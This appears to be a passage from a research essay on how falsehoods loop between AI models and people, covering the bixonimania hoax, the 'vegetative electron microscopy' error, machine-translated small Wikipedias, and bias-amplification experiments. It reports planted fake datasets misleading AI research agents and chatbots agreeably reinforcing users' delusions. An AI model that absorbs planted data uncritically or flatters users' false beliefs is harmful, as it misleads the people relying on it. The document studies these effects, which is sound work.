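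These fakes contained no jokes, so they were harder to spot than the bixonimania preprints. But unlike bixonimania, they had to compete with genuine data on well-studied subjects. Planted material can evidently succeed outside data voids if the system doesn't check its source.

Checking helped a great deal. In a second set of runs, Gyevnár and colleagues told some agents to behave like rigorous, sceptical scientists, and 17% of those runs still ended in an unqualified false conclusion. None did when the agents also had to audit the origin of each dataset. The audit's most useful warning signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical oddities. The audit also looked for papers that cited the dataset, but citations can be misleading, as the next stage of the bixonimania story shows.

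### One sentence in a medical journal

Bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, on 27 November 2024. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In the discussion, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of this condition "linked to blue light exposure", and they cited the second preprint.

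The invented disease suited the authors' results, in which patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. The sentence about bixonimania comes directly after their conclusion that screen time makes dark circles worse, and appears to explain why. The reference list gives the preprint's full title, which ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design" (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial), but apparently neither the authors nor the reviewers looked closely at it.

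Nobody has established how the authors found the preprint. They may have asked a chatbot about screens and eyelids, which would mean the falsehood passed from a model into human writing. But they may equally have found it through an ordinary search for articles on blue light, with no language model involved. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that scientists increasingly take references from AI tools without reading them, which may well be true in general but isn't evidence about this article.

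She also believes the article made chatbots more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the disease by name. This is plausible, since a search would have returned an additional, more respectable page. But Scientific American's interview describes no comparison of answers before and after November 2024, and several chatbots had already called the disease real that spring.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* had contacted the journal. The notice mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The false sentence had been in the literature for 16 months. Preprints.org withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024) on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature*'s report, because of "fabricated and non-authentic content". The preprint had been online for almost two years, even though it openly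 described its participants as made up.

### A dot and a column break

The term "vegetative electron microscopy" arose by accident. Scientists use scanning electron microscopes, which build an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface. But "vegetative" describes plant growth or, in bacteria, actively growing cells, and it makes no sense as the name of a type of microscopy.

A Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed the phrase in an article and commented on it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists criticise published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then searched for the phrase and found it in several other papers. Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in scientific publishing, later counted nearly two dozen.

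Magazinov proposed that the phrase began with a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" appears in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that reads straight across both columns will join them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) identifies two articles from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews* whose digital versions contain errors of this kind.

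Readers of Retraction Watch suggested a different origin. The Persian words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot, so an author or a translation program that misread the dot would turn a scanning microscope into a vegetative one. Snoswell and colleagues accept this explanation for two papers by Iranian scientists from 2017 and 2019, which used the phrase in English captions and abstracts.

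Both errors may have happened, but the translation error explains the papers better. Most of the papers that Magazinov found had authors from Iran. When the publisher MDPI corrected one paper, it changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits the idea that the authors had meant "scanning". The old scans could still have taught language models the phrase, even if none of these authors saw them.

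### A publisher's defence

Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the paper that the chemist had found, for reasons including compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. Retraction Watch reports that the paper matched a Persian-language advertisement for authorship posted on the messaging service Telegram in 2022. This suggests the involvement of a paper mill, a business that produces scientific papers and sells authorship.

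Elsevier defended the phrase, which had appeared in February 2024 in an article about cellulose in the journal *Industrial Crops and Products*. The article's senior author was one of the journal's editors. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief considered the phrase short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and was content with it. Magazinov pointed out that the cellulose came from bacteria, so there was no vegetative structure to examine. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

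The editor's defence shows how errors can become established. Once the phrase was in print, he could work out a meaning that made it seem reasonable, even if he had never heard of the technique before. A later author could then have cited a respected journal for it.

### Which models completed the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving each model part of a passage from the original papers and checking whether it continued with the phrase or with something more sensible. Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 (2020) did so consistently. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations were all forms of the phrase. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, also produced it.

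The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. That fits the test results because Common Crawl supplied most of GPT-3's training text and none of GPT-2's or BERT's. But GPT-3's size could also explain the results, since it was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare phrases. The test can't separate these explanations or show whether the model learned the phrase from the faulty scans, the Iranian papers or both.

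A model may complete a passage with the invented term but never suggest the technique to a scientist who asks how to photograph a cell. The test therefore shows that the models had learned the error, but not that they were passing it on to people.

Snoswell and colleagues suspect that models did pass the phrase on, partly because it became more common in the 2020s. Magazinov suggested that an AI program had picked it up and that a network of fraudulent authors had then copied the machine-written text from paper to paper. But the 2017 and 2019 papers are older than GPT-3, and the first paper to attract attention was published before ChatGPT came out. The phrase also appeared mostly in papers by Iranian scientists, which counts against a large role for chatbots. A Persian translation error or copying within one network would produce that pattern, whereas a chatbot that recommended the phrase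 would have spread it among scientists in many countries.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the many successors to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The same test would now be less informative, because recent training text includes many articles about the error and a newer model could have learned the phrase from them. It would be more useful to ask the model what vegetative electron microscopy is, or to have it edit a paper that contains the phrase and see whether it flags the phrase.

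### Falsehoods that spread through search alone

Search engines can repeat an invention without being trained on it. In 2023 Daniel Griffin, who had recently finished a doctorate on web search, asked the chatbots Claude and Pi to summarise "A Short History of Searching", supposedly a 1948 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon wrote no such paper, but the chatbots summarised it. Griffin posted their answers on his blog as examples of chatbot error. In October, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that Microsoft's Bing had presented the paper as real, based on Griffin's posts.

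Bing's users could not see that Griffin was criticising the answers, although his own readers could. The admission that the bixonimania preprint was made up and the "citation needed" label in one of the Wikipedia cases were lost in the same way. Extracts often omit such warnings, which then cannot protect the people who read the claim.

In January 2026, Lily Ray, a specialist in search rankings, tested this deliberately by publishing a post about an update to Google's search algorithm that had never happened. She added that Google had completed the update between slices of leftover pizza. According to the BBC, ChatGPT and Google's AI soon repeated the story, including the pizza. That detail clearly identified her post as the source, because no other page could have supplied it. Ray later took the post down.

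The table compares the evidence for the four links of the repetition loop in each case. In the last column, "uptake" means that a model or search engine used something a person wrote after a model first stated the falsehood.

| Case | Statement by a model | Belief | Writing | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania | Observed | Inferred from the *Cureus* article | Observed, but perhaps not because of a chatbot | Inferred |
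| Vegetative electron microscopy | Observed only in completion tests | One editor accepted the phrase | Observed, but the role of models is inferred | Inferred |
| Shannon's paper | Observed | None: Griffin knew it was false | Observed | Observed, through search |
| Pizza update | Observed | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |

The invented Shannon paper is the only case shown to have gone from a model to a person's website and back into an automated answer, and it did so without anyone believing it. In the other cases, investigators observed some of the steps but had to guess how they were connected. People planted the falsehoods in the bixonimania and pizza update cases, so those two show that a model will pick up a new claim, but not that it will start one.

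### What publicity changed

Publicity seems to have largely corrected what chatbots say about bixonimania. After *Nature*'s report, several began to describe the disease as invented. Searches for the word once returned little except the team's own pages, but now return news stories and a Wikipedia article about the hoax. The retraction and withdrawal also helped, but they would probably have made less difference alone, since copies of both documents remain online.

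The microscopy phrase is harder to remove. Publicity led to at least one correction, and the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches 130 million articles every week for signs of fraud, now flags the phrase. But news reports can't change a model that has already learned it. Developers could delete every page containing the phrase from the next training corpus. Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. Keeping those articles is probably better, because a new model could learn from them that the term is an error.

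Both terms are poor guides to popular myths, partly because they spread so easily. Two blog posts and two preprints were enough to make bixonimania look real because there was nothing else to find about it. Two more posts about knuckle-cracking would make no such difference because much has already been written on the subject.

Correcting a popular myth is also harder than these cases suggest. Few people had believed in bixonimania, and a single prominent article could outweigh everything written in favour of it. Decades of articles have not ended the myth about cracking knuckles.

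Few people ask about an obscure term, so a false answer about one reaches a small audience. A popular myth already has millions of believers, so even a slight increase in how often chatbots repeat it could mislead more people than bixonimania did.

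## Machine translation and the small Wikipedias

In September 2025, Jacob Judah described in MIT Technology Review how errors can circulate between Wikipedia and translation programs. People who don't know a language use a program to translate articles into it and publish them on that language's Wikipedia. Developers train newer translation programs and language models on these pages, and the programs and models learn the translation errors. When people use the newer programs to write more articles, the errors go back into Wikipedia.

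Some of these errors are factual, such as a page on the Greenlandic Wikipedia that gave Canada a population of 41. More often the language itself is wrong, with broken grammar or words that no speaker would use. These language errors can pass through a repetition loop just as popular falsehoods do, because a model that learns a wrong word will use it again. There is good evidence that machine translations reach these Wikipedias and that developers train models on them, but much weaker evidence that the same errors return in later translations.

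### Articles by people who don't speak the language

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, began managing the Greenlandic edition about four years before Judah's article. He started by deleting almost everything, because almost none of its authors spoke the language. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, which reproduces a decision by Wikipedia's Language Committee, gives a similar account. Only one or two of the roughly 60,000 Greenlandic speakers had contributed in twenty years, and most articles were short or unintelligible. The machine-made text came first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate. The two accounts probably aren't independent, since both rely on what the edition's only active administrator found.

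Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine examined the edition in Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic spoken in northern Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. These estimates are rough and not directly comparable, because the Inuktitut figure would include a page with one translated paragraph, whereas the African figures are for whole articles.

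The Egyptian Arabic edition is better documented because researchers have studied its records. Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, found that two registered users had created over 95% of its 1.6 million articles. A few users made more than a million articles by running simple English templates through Google Translate without checking the results. The two most prolific were administrators of the edition until May 2020, when Wikipedia's global administrators removed their powers. Almost half of the articles have fewer than 50 words.

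Wikipedia's own statistics don't show this. They count only articles by registered bots as bot-written, so they attribute practically the whole Egyptian edition to people. Even a developer who excluded bot articles would remove only about 15 and keep the million translations.

### How much small languages depend on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the English text available for training, but it can be a large part of what is available in a small language. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a public training corpus drawn from web pages saved between 2013 and April 2024, covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with Wikipedia or the Bible.

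The researchers give only a combined figure for the two, so it doesn't show how much of the text comes from Wikipedia. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, also relies on dictionaries, filtered web pages and the Bible, which is available in more than 2,000 languages. Bible translations help offset faulty Wikipedia text because translators usually prepare them with great care. But their language is often old and formal, and they don't cover modern subjects such as football clubs or vaccines. On those subjects, a faulty Wikipedia article may be one of very few texts available, even when it is a small share of the whole corpus.

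Many languages also have so little training text that one person could noticeably alter its makeup. About three-quarters of the language and script combinations in FineWeb2 have no more than 1,000 documents. An enthusiast who published 1,000 machine-translated articles in one of these languages could match or outnumber everything else in its corpus, while the same number of articles would make no measurable difference in English.

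Developers train language models on such pages. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which describes a set of models for Egyptian Arabic, lists a September 2024 copy of the Egyptian Wikipedia among its training data. The copy had over 1.6 million pages and about 80 million words. The project also used 439 million words of Egyptian Arabic from FineWeb2, so Wikipedia supplied roughly 15% of the words from the two sources.

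Quality filtering is weakest in the languages with the least text, where it would matter most. The developers of the open model Apertus added a multilingual Wikipedia corpus to their web data and filtered for quality only in the 20 languages with the most text. According to *Apertus* (2025), they left the others unfiltered because the amount of text drops off so quickly. This is understandable, since a strict filter might leave some languages with almost nothing.

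Wikipedia also influences which other web pages are selected for a training corpus. FineWeb2's developers set many of their filters separately for each language, using that language's Wikipedia, where one existed, as a sample of normal text. Some samples contained so much English that English words appeared in the list of the language's most common words, and the developers had to correct for this. A poor Wikipedia can therefore distort which other pages are selected, even if the developers leave its articles out of the corpus.

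### Whether the pages make models worse

In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model from scratch on each of three Arabic Wikipedias. They gave the models 160 sentences about Arab countries, each missing one word, such as the name of Egypt's currency, and checked whether the right word was among a model's best guesses.

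| Wikipedia edition | Articles | Words | Right word in top 10 | Right word in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 1.2 million | 259 million | 43% | 51% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.6 million | 66 million | 8% | 35% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6,426 | 0.7 million | 0% | 1% |

The model trained on the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia did far worse than the one trained on the standard Arabic edition, although the Egyptian edition had more articles. The researchers blame the template translations, but the standard edition also had four times as many words. The Moroccan edition, which they consider more representative of its speakers, produced the worst model of the three because it was tiny. The comparison can't separate the effects of translation, size and dialect.

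Another of their tests is more informative because it stays within one edition. When they removed the bot-written articles from the standard Arabic edition, the right word was among the model's top ten guesses for 73 sentences instead of 69. That gain could easily be chance, but removing the articles evidently did no harm. They made up 40% of the edition's articles but were so short that they held only about 3% of its words.

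Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, tested a similar clean-up on a larger scale. They removed text in the wrong script, identical articles and near-copies from every Wikipedia except the English one. This eliminated 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles from the removal of identical copies alone, and many of these contained only a single word meaning "reference".

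The researchers then trained small models on the original and the cleaned text in 50 languages and tested them on sorting passages by topic. Most scores changed by less than five points out of 100. Cleaning raised the score for Cebuano, a Philippine language whose Wikipedia is 99% bot-written, by 12 points. It lowered the score for Acehnese, spoken in Indonesia, by 12 points after the filters removed more than half of that Wikipedia's 13,000 articles. But when the researchers adapted a model already trained on many other languages, cleaning the Acehnese text raised the score by eight points. Poor text seems to help when a model has almost nothing else to learn from, but to do harm when the model has already been trained on other languages.

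These results concern junk text in general. The filters find repetition and foreign scripts, so they catch a translation only if it follows a template or leaves passages in another alphabet. An Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, is mostly a copy of the English one. The filters would miss a varied translation full of wrong words. The tests also measured whether models could recognise topics and answer questions, and a model can do both while writing the language badly.

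Machine translations can even improve a translation program if developers use them the right way. In a method called back-translation, developers have a machine translate genuine English sentences into the small language, then train a program to recover the original English from those translations. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that, for a group of 84 languages with very little data, this raised the quality of translation into English by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, on top of 12.5 points from sentence pairs found on the web.

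That method trains the program to translate the faulty sentence into the genuine one, so the program learns to read the small language without learning to write the machine's mistakes. On Wikipedia, however, the faulty sentence looks like something a speaker wrote, and a language model that trains on it learns to produce more of the same. The developers of a translation program also know which sentences their own machine made, whereas nobody has labelled the ones on Wikipedia.

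No published study seems to have traced an error from a machine-translated article, where it first appeared, to a later program that made it only after training on that article, and then into new articles. Developers could test the middle step by training two copies of a translation program, one with the suspect pages and one without, and having fluent speakers check the output of both for errors. Until someone does this, the claim that later translations inherit the errors is a reasonable inference from how these models learn, but the size of the effect is unknown. Programs also improve for other reasons, so later translations may contain fewer errors overall even if some old ones persist.

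### A loop with hardly any believers

In the imaginary example of the knuckle myth, only one chatbot answer in 500 became a new page, because few readers believed it and few believers published it. An editor who pastes every machine translation into Wikipedia turns all of them into pages, so the two steps that normally weaken the loop most, belief and publication, weaken it almost not at all.

An editor can publish a translated article without believing it, or even being able to read it, as long as they think the translation is probably good. Many such editors presumably mean to help, and an edition with thousands of articles looks healthier than one with fifty. The loop can therefore run without persuading any speaker of the language, and two people were enough to fill the Egyptian edition.

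On the English Wikipedia, a reader would probably soon correct a page that gave Canada 41 inhabitants, because many people would notice the error and any of them could fix it. The Greenlandic edition had only one active administrator to make such corrections. Many Greenlanders also read Danish or English, so they can use another edition when an article makes no sense. The error then stays in the article, where it misleads no readers, but the next model trained on the text can learn it.

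English also has an enormous amount of text that is independent of Wikipedia. If one article contains a wrong word, a model will still learn the correct one from millions of uses elsewhere. Fresh human text also limits model collapse, but small languages have little of it. They are closer to a data void where the missing information is text in the language itself.

The number of speakers doesn't determine whether a Wikipedia fills up with machine translation. Egyptian Arabic has tens of millions of speakers, but they do most of their formal writing in standard Arabic, so the Egyptian Arabic edition had few editors to resist a flood of translations. Tatariya and colleagues put 113 of the languages with the least available data in their top group for quality, and suggest that dedicated communities look after those editions. Their filters can't recognise most machine translation, so some of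 these editions may be worse than they look, but the result still suggests that a small Wikipedia can stay clean if a few people care for it.

Automatic checks are a poor substitute for those people. Tatariya and colleagues wanted to find text in the wrong language, but most programs that could identify all of Wikipedia's languages had been trained on Wikipedia. A program trained partly on bad translations might classify more of them as genuine. They checked the script instead, but that check can't detect English in an edition that uses the Latin alphabet.

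### Closing an edition or adding to it

The Language Committee accepted the proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia on 12 September 2025. It cited the risk of harm to the language, the lack of active users and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, a site where volunteers build up an edition until it is ready for its own site. There seems to be no public account of what has since happened to the articles, or of whether translation into Greenlandic has changed.

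Closing the edition should stop people from adding new nonsense to it, but can't remove text that developers have already copied. A corpus that goes back to 2013, as FineWeb2 does, may still contain pages that Wehr deleted years ago. Closure also removes a place where Greenlanders could have published good text. That was a small loss because the edition had so few contributors, but the loss would be greater in a language with even a handful of active writers.

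Deletion is less drastic, but it requires someone who knows the language well enough to decide what to delete. Edit records can reduce the work. Alshahrani and colleagues used the length of Egyptian articles and their edit histories to train a program that flags likely template translations, and they put it online for anyone to use. The approach works well when a few accounts mass-produce articles, but it would probably do less well against many editors who each add a few translated pages.

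Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers. Judah reports that its Wikipedia has thousands of articles and that fluent speakers check them, because the community puts quality before quantity. Unlike the Greenlandic edition, it is protected by readers who notice errors and by new articles that give models more good text to learn from.

Inari Saami may also have been lucky that Google Translate did not offer the language, so outsiders had no easy way to flood the edition with machine-translated articles. That protection was never complete, since the University of Tartu added Inari Saami to its own translation program in 2022, according to *Large Models, Small Data* (Fišel, 2025). As translation systems cover more languages, other communities will have to rely on people checking the text.

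Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, describes community-led work on Inuktitut language tools, whose developers argue that the community should keep control of the technology as well as the text. A community that builds its own translator can choose the training text and leave out the doubtful Wikipedia pages. It can't make outside companies do the same, so good Inuktitut text on the open web would still be useful.

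## An experiment in which people and an algorithm trained each other

Nobody seems to have followed an error from people into a language model's training data and back into people's beliefs. The closest experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), used pictures of faces. The researchers trained an algorithm on people's slightly biased answers and then had new people work with it. The new people became more biased than the first group had been.

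### From people to an algorithm and back

Fifty people looked at pictures that each showed 12 faces for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy expressions in known proportions, so they knew the right answer for every picture. Exactly half of the pictures were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias shrank with practice, as "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first quarter of the task to 52% in the rest.

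The researchers used these 5,000 answers to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to do the same task. The network classified 65% of 300 new pictures as "more sad", although only half of them were.

Fifty new people then judged 150 pictures alone and 300 with the network. For each of the 300, they answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched about a third of the time.

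More importantly, people became more likely to answer "more sad" even before they saw the network's answer to a picture. They did so 50% of the time when they worked alone, 51% over the first 50 pictures with the network, and 61% over the last 50. They couldn't have copied these answers, so they had picked up the network's bias.

The bias had therefore grown from three percentage points in the first group to 11 by the end. The researchers did not train a second network on the new answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing. Researchers can study that question with mathematical models of the loop.

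### Why the network exaggerated the bias

When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias, so it was not biased by design. To find out what caused the exaggeration, they trained it on answers of differing quality.

| Answers used for training | Share that were correct | "More sad" in training | "More sad" in the network's answers |
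|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct answers with a few switched to "more sad" | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers, tilted towards "more sad" | 50% | 53% | 100% |

The last three sets had the same small bias, but the network exaggerated it only when the answers were unreliable. If nothing in a picture helps to predict the answer, and 53% of the answers are "more sad", the best strategy is to say "more sad" every time, which is right 53% of the time. Saying it for a random 53% of the pictures would be right only about half the time.

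Language models can exaggerate a majority in a similar way when they favour the most likely words. The experiment suggests that this matters most when the training text gives a model little other information. Text about a famous myth usually contains reasons and evidence, while text about an obscure claim may contain little more than the claim.

### The same chain without an algorithm

People also influence each other, so Glickman and Sharot ran a chain made up only of people. A second group saw 100 pictures with the first group's answers, and each member then judged ten new pictures. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. A third group then worked with the second group's answers and did not become significantly more biased.

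This comparison shows that it was the network that exaggerated the bias. It doesn't show that people resist other people's biases, because the third group saw answers much less biased than the network's. The researchers therefore ran two more versions in which they misled people about the source of the answers. The table gives the rise in "more sad" answers compared with working alone.

| Source of the answers | What people were told | Rise in "more sad" answers | Switched after a disagreement |
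|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | Network | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

People switched far more often when they thought the other answer came from an AI, whether or not it did. But they picked up the network's bias even when they thought the network was a person, so trust in machines can't be the whole explanation. The network's answers were more consistent than people's, which may have made the bias easier to learn.

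### Accurate and biased algorithms

In another experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did this alone and then with three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. People gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer.

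When people worked with the biased algorithm, their own estimates rose from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with that algorithm for longer, and their estimates averaged 5 points too high. They had taken on about a fifth of its bias. The algorithm with errors in both directions caused no significant bias.

The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. People again gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they had become better at the task itself. A chatbot that reliably rejects myths might likewise improve its users' judgement, although people in an earlier experiment did not get better at spotting fake news after discussing it with an accurate chatbot.

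People did not notice how much the biased algorithm had affected them. On a scale from one to seven, they rated its influence about a point lower than the accurate algorithm's, though Glickman and Sharot found no difference in the actual effects. That finding is only approximate, because the researchers had to compare an increase in bias with an improvement in accuracy. But people also rated the biased algorithm no more influential than the one with errors in both directions, even though only the biased one had shifted their estimates.

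### Pictures of financial managers

The last main experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men, although fewer than half of American financial managers are men of any race. Fifty people saw these pictures in sets of three, with each set shown for 1.5 seconds. Before and after, they chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders.

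The share who chose a white man rose from 32% to 38%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%. The effect appeared again in a follow-up experiment. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, because they answered the same question right after seeing many "financial managers". Even so, this experiment is the closest of the three to popular falsehoods, since it concerns a belief about the world.

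### How far the results apply to falsehoods

The faces and dots disappeared within a second, and people could not check their answers. Someone who reads that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis can look it up, ask a doctor or remember reading that it is a myth. The results therefore probably apply better to vague impressions, such as how dangerous a city is, than to definite claims with a well-known answer.

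The network was also tiny compared with a language model, and it learned only from the 5,000 answers, without corrections or post-training. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the bias lasts, and in the repetition loop it would have to last until the person wrote something.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, show that such a bias can at least persist after people stop using the algorithm. In their first experiment, 175 students decided whether tissue samples came from patients with an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave wrong advice for every sample with 40% dark cells and correct advice for all the others. While using it, students who were told nothing about its accuracy got 29% of the samples with 40% dark cells wrong. After the researchers disconnected the AI, these students still got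 19% of such samples wrong, compared with 3% of the equally difficult samples with 60% dark cells.

These students guessed fairly accurately how often the AI was wrong, yet it still misled them. Students who had read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made fewer errors, 13% with the AI and 7% after it was disconnected, though the reduction after disconnection was not significant. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much of the bias people acquired. That is more encouraging than the research on the illusory truth effect, in which general warnings made no significant difference. But the warning gave students a reason to recheck the evidence in front of them, and chatbot users often have no other evidence to check.

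### Later studies with language models

No published study seems to have repeated the whole chain with a language model and factual claims, but researchers have tested parts of it. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models showed a stronger bias than humans when judging people's competence from their faces. This suggests that language models can also exaggerate a human bias, though the researchers had told the models to rely on their instincts when unsure.

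*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 782 participants, that tested the effect on people. Participants looked at strangers' faces and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions, first alone and then with advice. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes removed or reversed the bias, but had a weaker influence. In two of the experiments, the advice was a description written by GPT-3.5, and the pattern was similar.

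The researchers had chosen the traits for GPT-3.5 to describe, so the model did not add the bias itself. The advice also stayed on the screen while people chose, so some may have followed it without changing their impression. Still, if the difference between the two kinds of advice also holds for factual claims, it will be easier for a chatbot to strengthen a myth that people already half believe than to replace it.

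The effect of the AI label may not carry over from faces to arguments. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model presented as either an AI or a human. The model persuaded people despite the AI label. People may trust a machine more to judge a picture than to judge a dispute.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is thin. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for traces of language models' errors in the forecasts people made on Metaculus, a website for estimating the probability of future events. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Asking a second chatbot therefore gives less protection against a shared error than asking a second person.

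Spiro then compared human forecasts on 179 questions shortly before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from people learning what would happen. This is weak evidence against the models influencing forecasters, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The later forecasts date from early 2023, before any of the three tested models existed.

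*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) nevertheless argues that biases compound from one generation of models to the next. It describes hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly. Those experiments support the claim that models pass biases to people, but not the claim that later models learned from the resulting decisions.

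### Beliefs that grow within one conversation

A person and a chatbot can also influence each other without any new training. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) names this process after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which post-training has made agreeable, treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more convinced and states it more strongly. The chatbot responds to the stronger version, and the cycle continues.

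The researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch, and another played the chatbot. The more paranoid either speaker's message was, the more paranoid the other's next message tended to be. But no people took part, and the researchers had told some of the simulated users to be paranoid and some of the chatbots to encourage them. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their account speculative and don't know how common the process is.

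Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested the idea on 390,447 messages from 19 real users who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many came to believe that the chatbot was conscious. The researchers used a language model to label the messages that endorsed a delusion, then built a statistical model of how earlier messages affected later ones. The statistical model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot.

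Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The strongest effect overall was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. By the model's estimate, these earlier messages raised the odds of another delusional message at least sevenfold for about a quarter of the chatbot's messages. The user's messages had that large an effect on only 3% of them. The chatbot's tendency to agree with users is therefore only part of the problem, since a chatbot also tends to stick to a false idea once it has endorsed it.

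These 19 people had unusually severe experiences, and many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The study also relies on the order of the messages, which can't prove that one message caused another. Mehta and colleagues point out that prolonging a delusion to test this would be unethical.

Unlike a loop through training data, this process leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The chatbot's answers change because the model receives the earlier conversation as part of its input with each reply. A new conversation begins without that text, unless the chatbot has a memory that carries some of it over. This process doesn't affect other users, whereas a falsehood learned in training can reach all of them.

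A single conversation can therefore strengthen a belief that hardly anyone else holds and no corpus supports. The conversation contributes to the repetition loop only if the user then spreads the belief. Someone who has spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot may be much more likely to publish their belief than someone who has read one wrong answer about knuckles, but far fewer people develop theories this way.

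## A mathematical model of the loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* models what happens to a shared error after many passes round the loop, in a simplified world with one chatbot and any number of people. If the trust between them is strong enough, they become certain of a wrong answer that no later evidence can correct; otherwise they find the right answer. The outcome depends on whether a simple product is above or below one, much as what happens to a falsehood depends on its loop gain.

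### Counting the same evidence twice

The problem starts with double counting. Suppose a neighbour who is right three times out of four reports that a local shop is closing. Someone who had thought this as likely as not should now think it 75% likely. If two more equally reliable neighbours found out separately and agree, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if those two only heard it from the first neighbour, the probability should stay at 75%, and a listener who doesn't know where they heard it will be far too confident.

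A chatbot can cause the same mistake on a larger scale. A person who consults it gets back an opinion that partly reflects their own, and may take it for an independent one. The person becomes more confident and says so. Developers then train the next version on the person's statements as if they were new, independent evidence.

### The threshold

In the mathematical version, *N* − 1 people and one chatbot estimate an unknown number. In every round, each makes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains some random error. The people don't talk to each other. Each person then combines their own measurements with the chatbot's latest belief, and the chatbot combines its measurements with all the people's latest beliefs.

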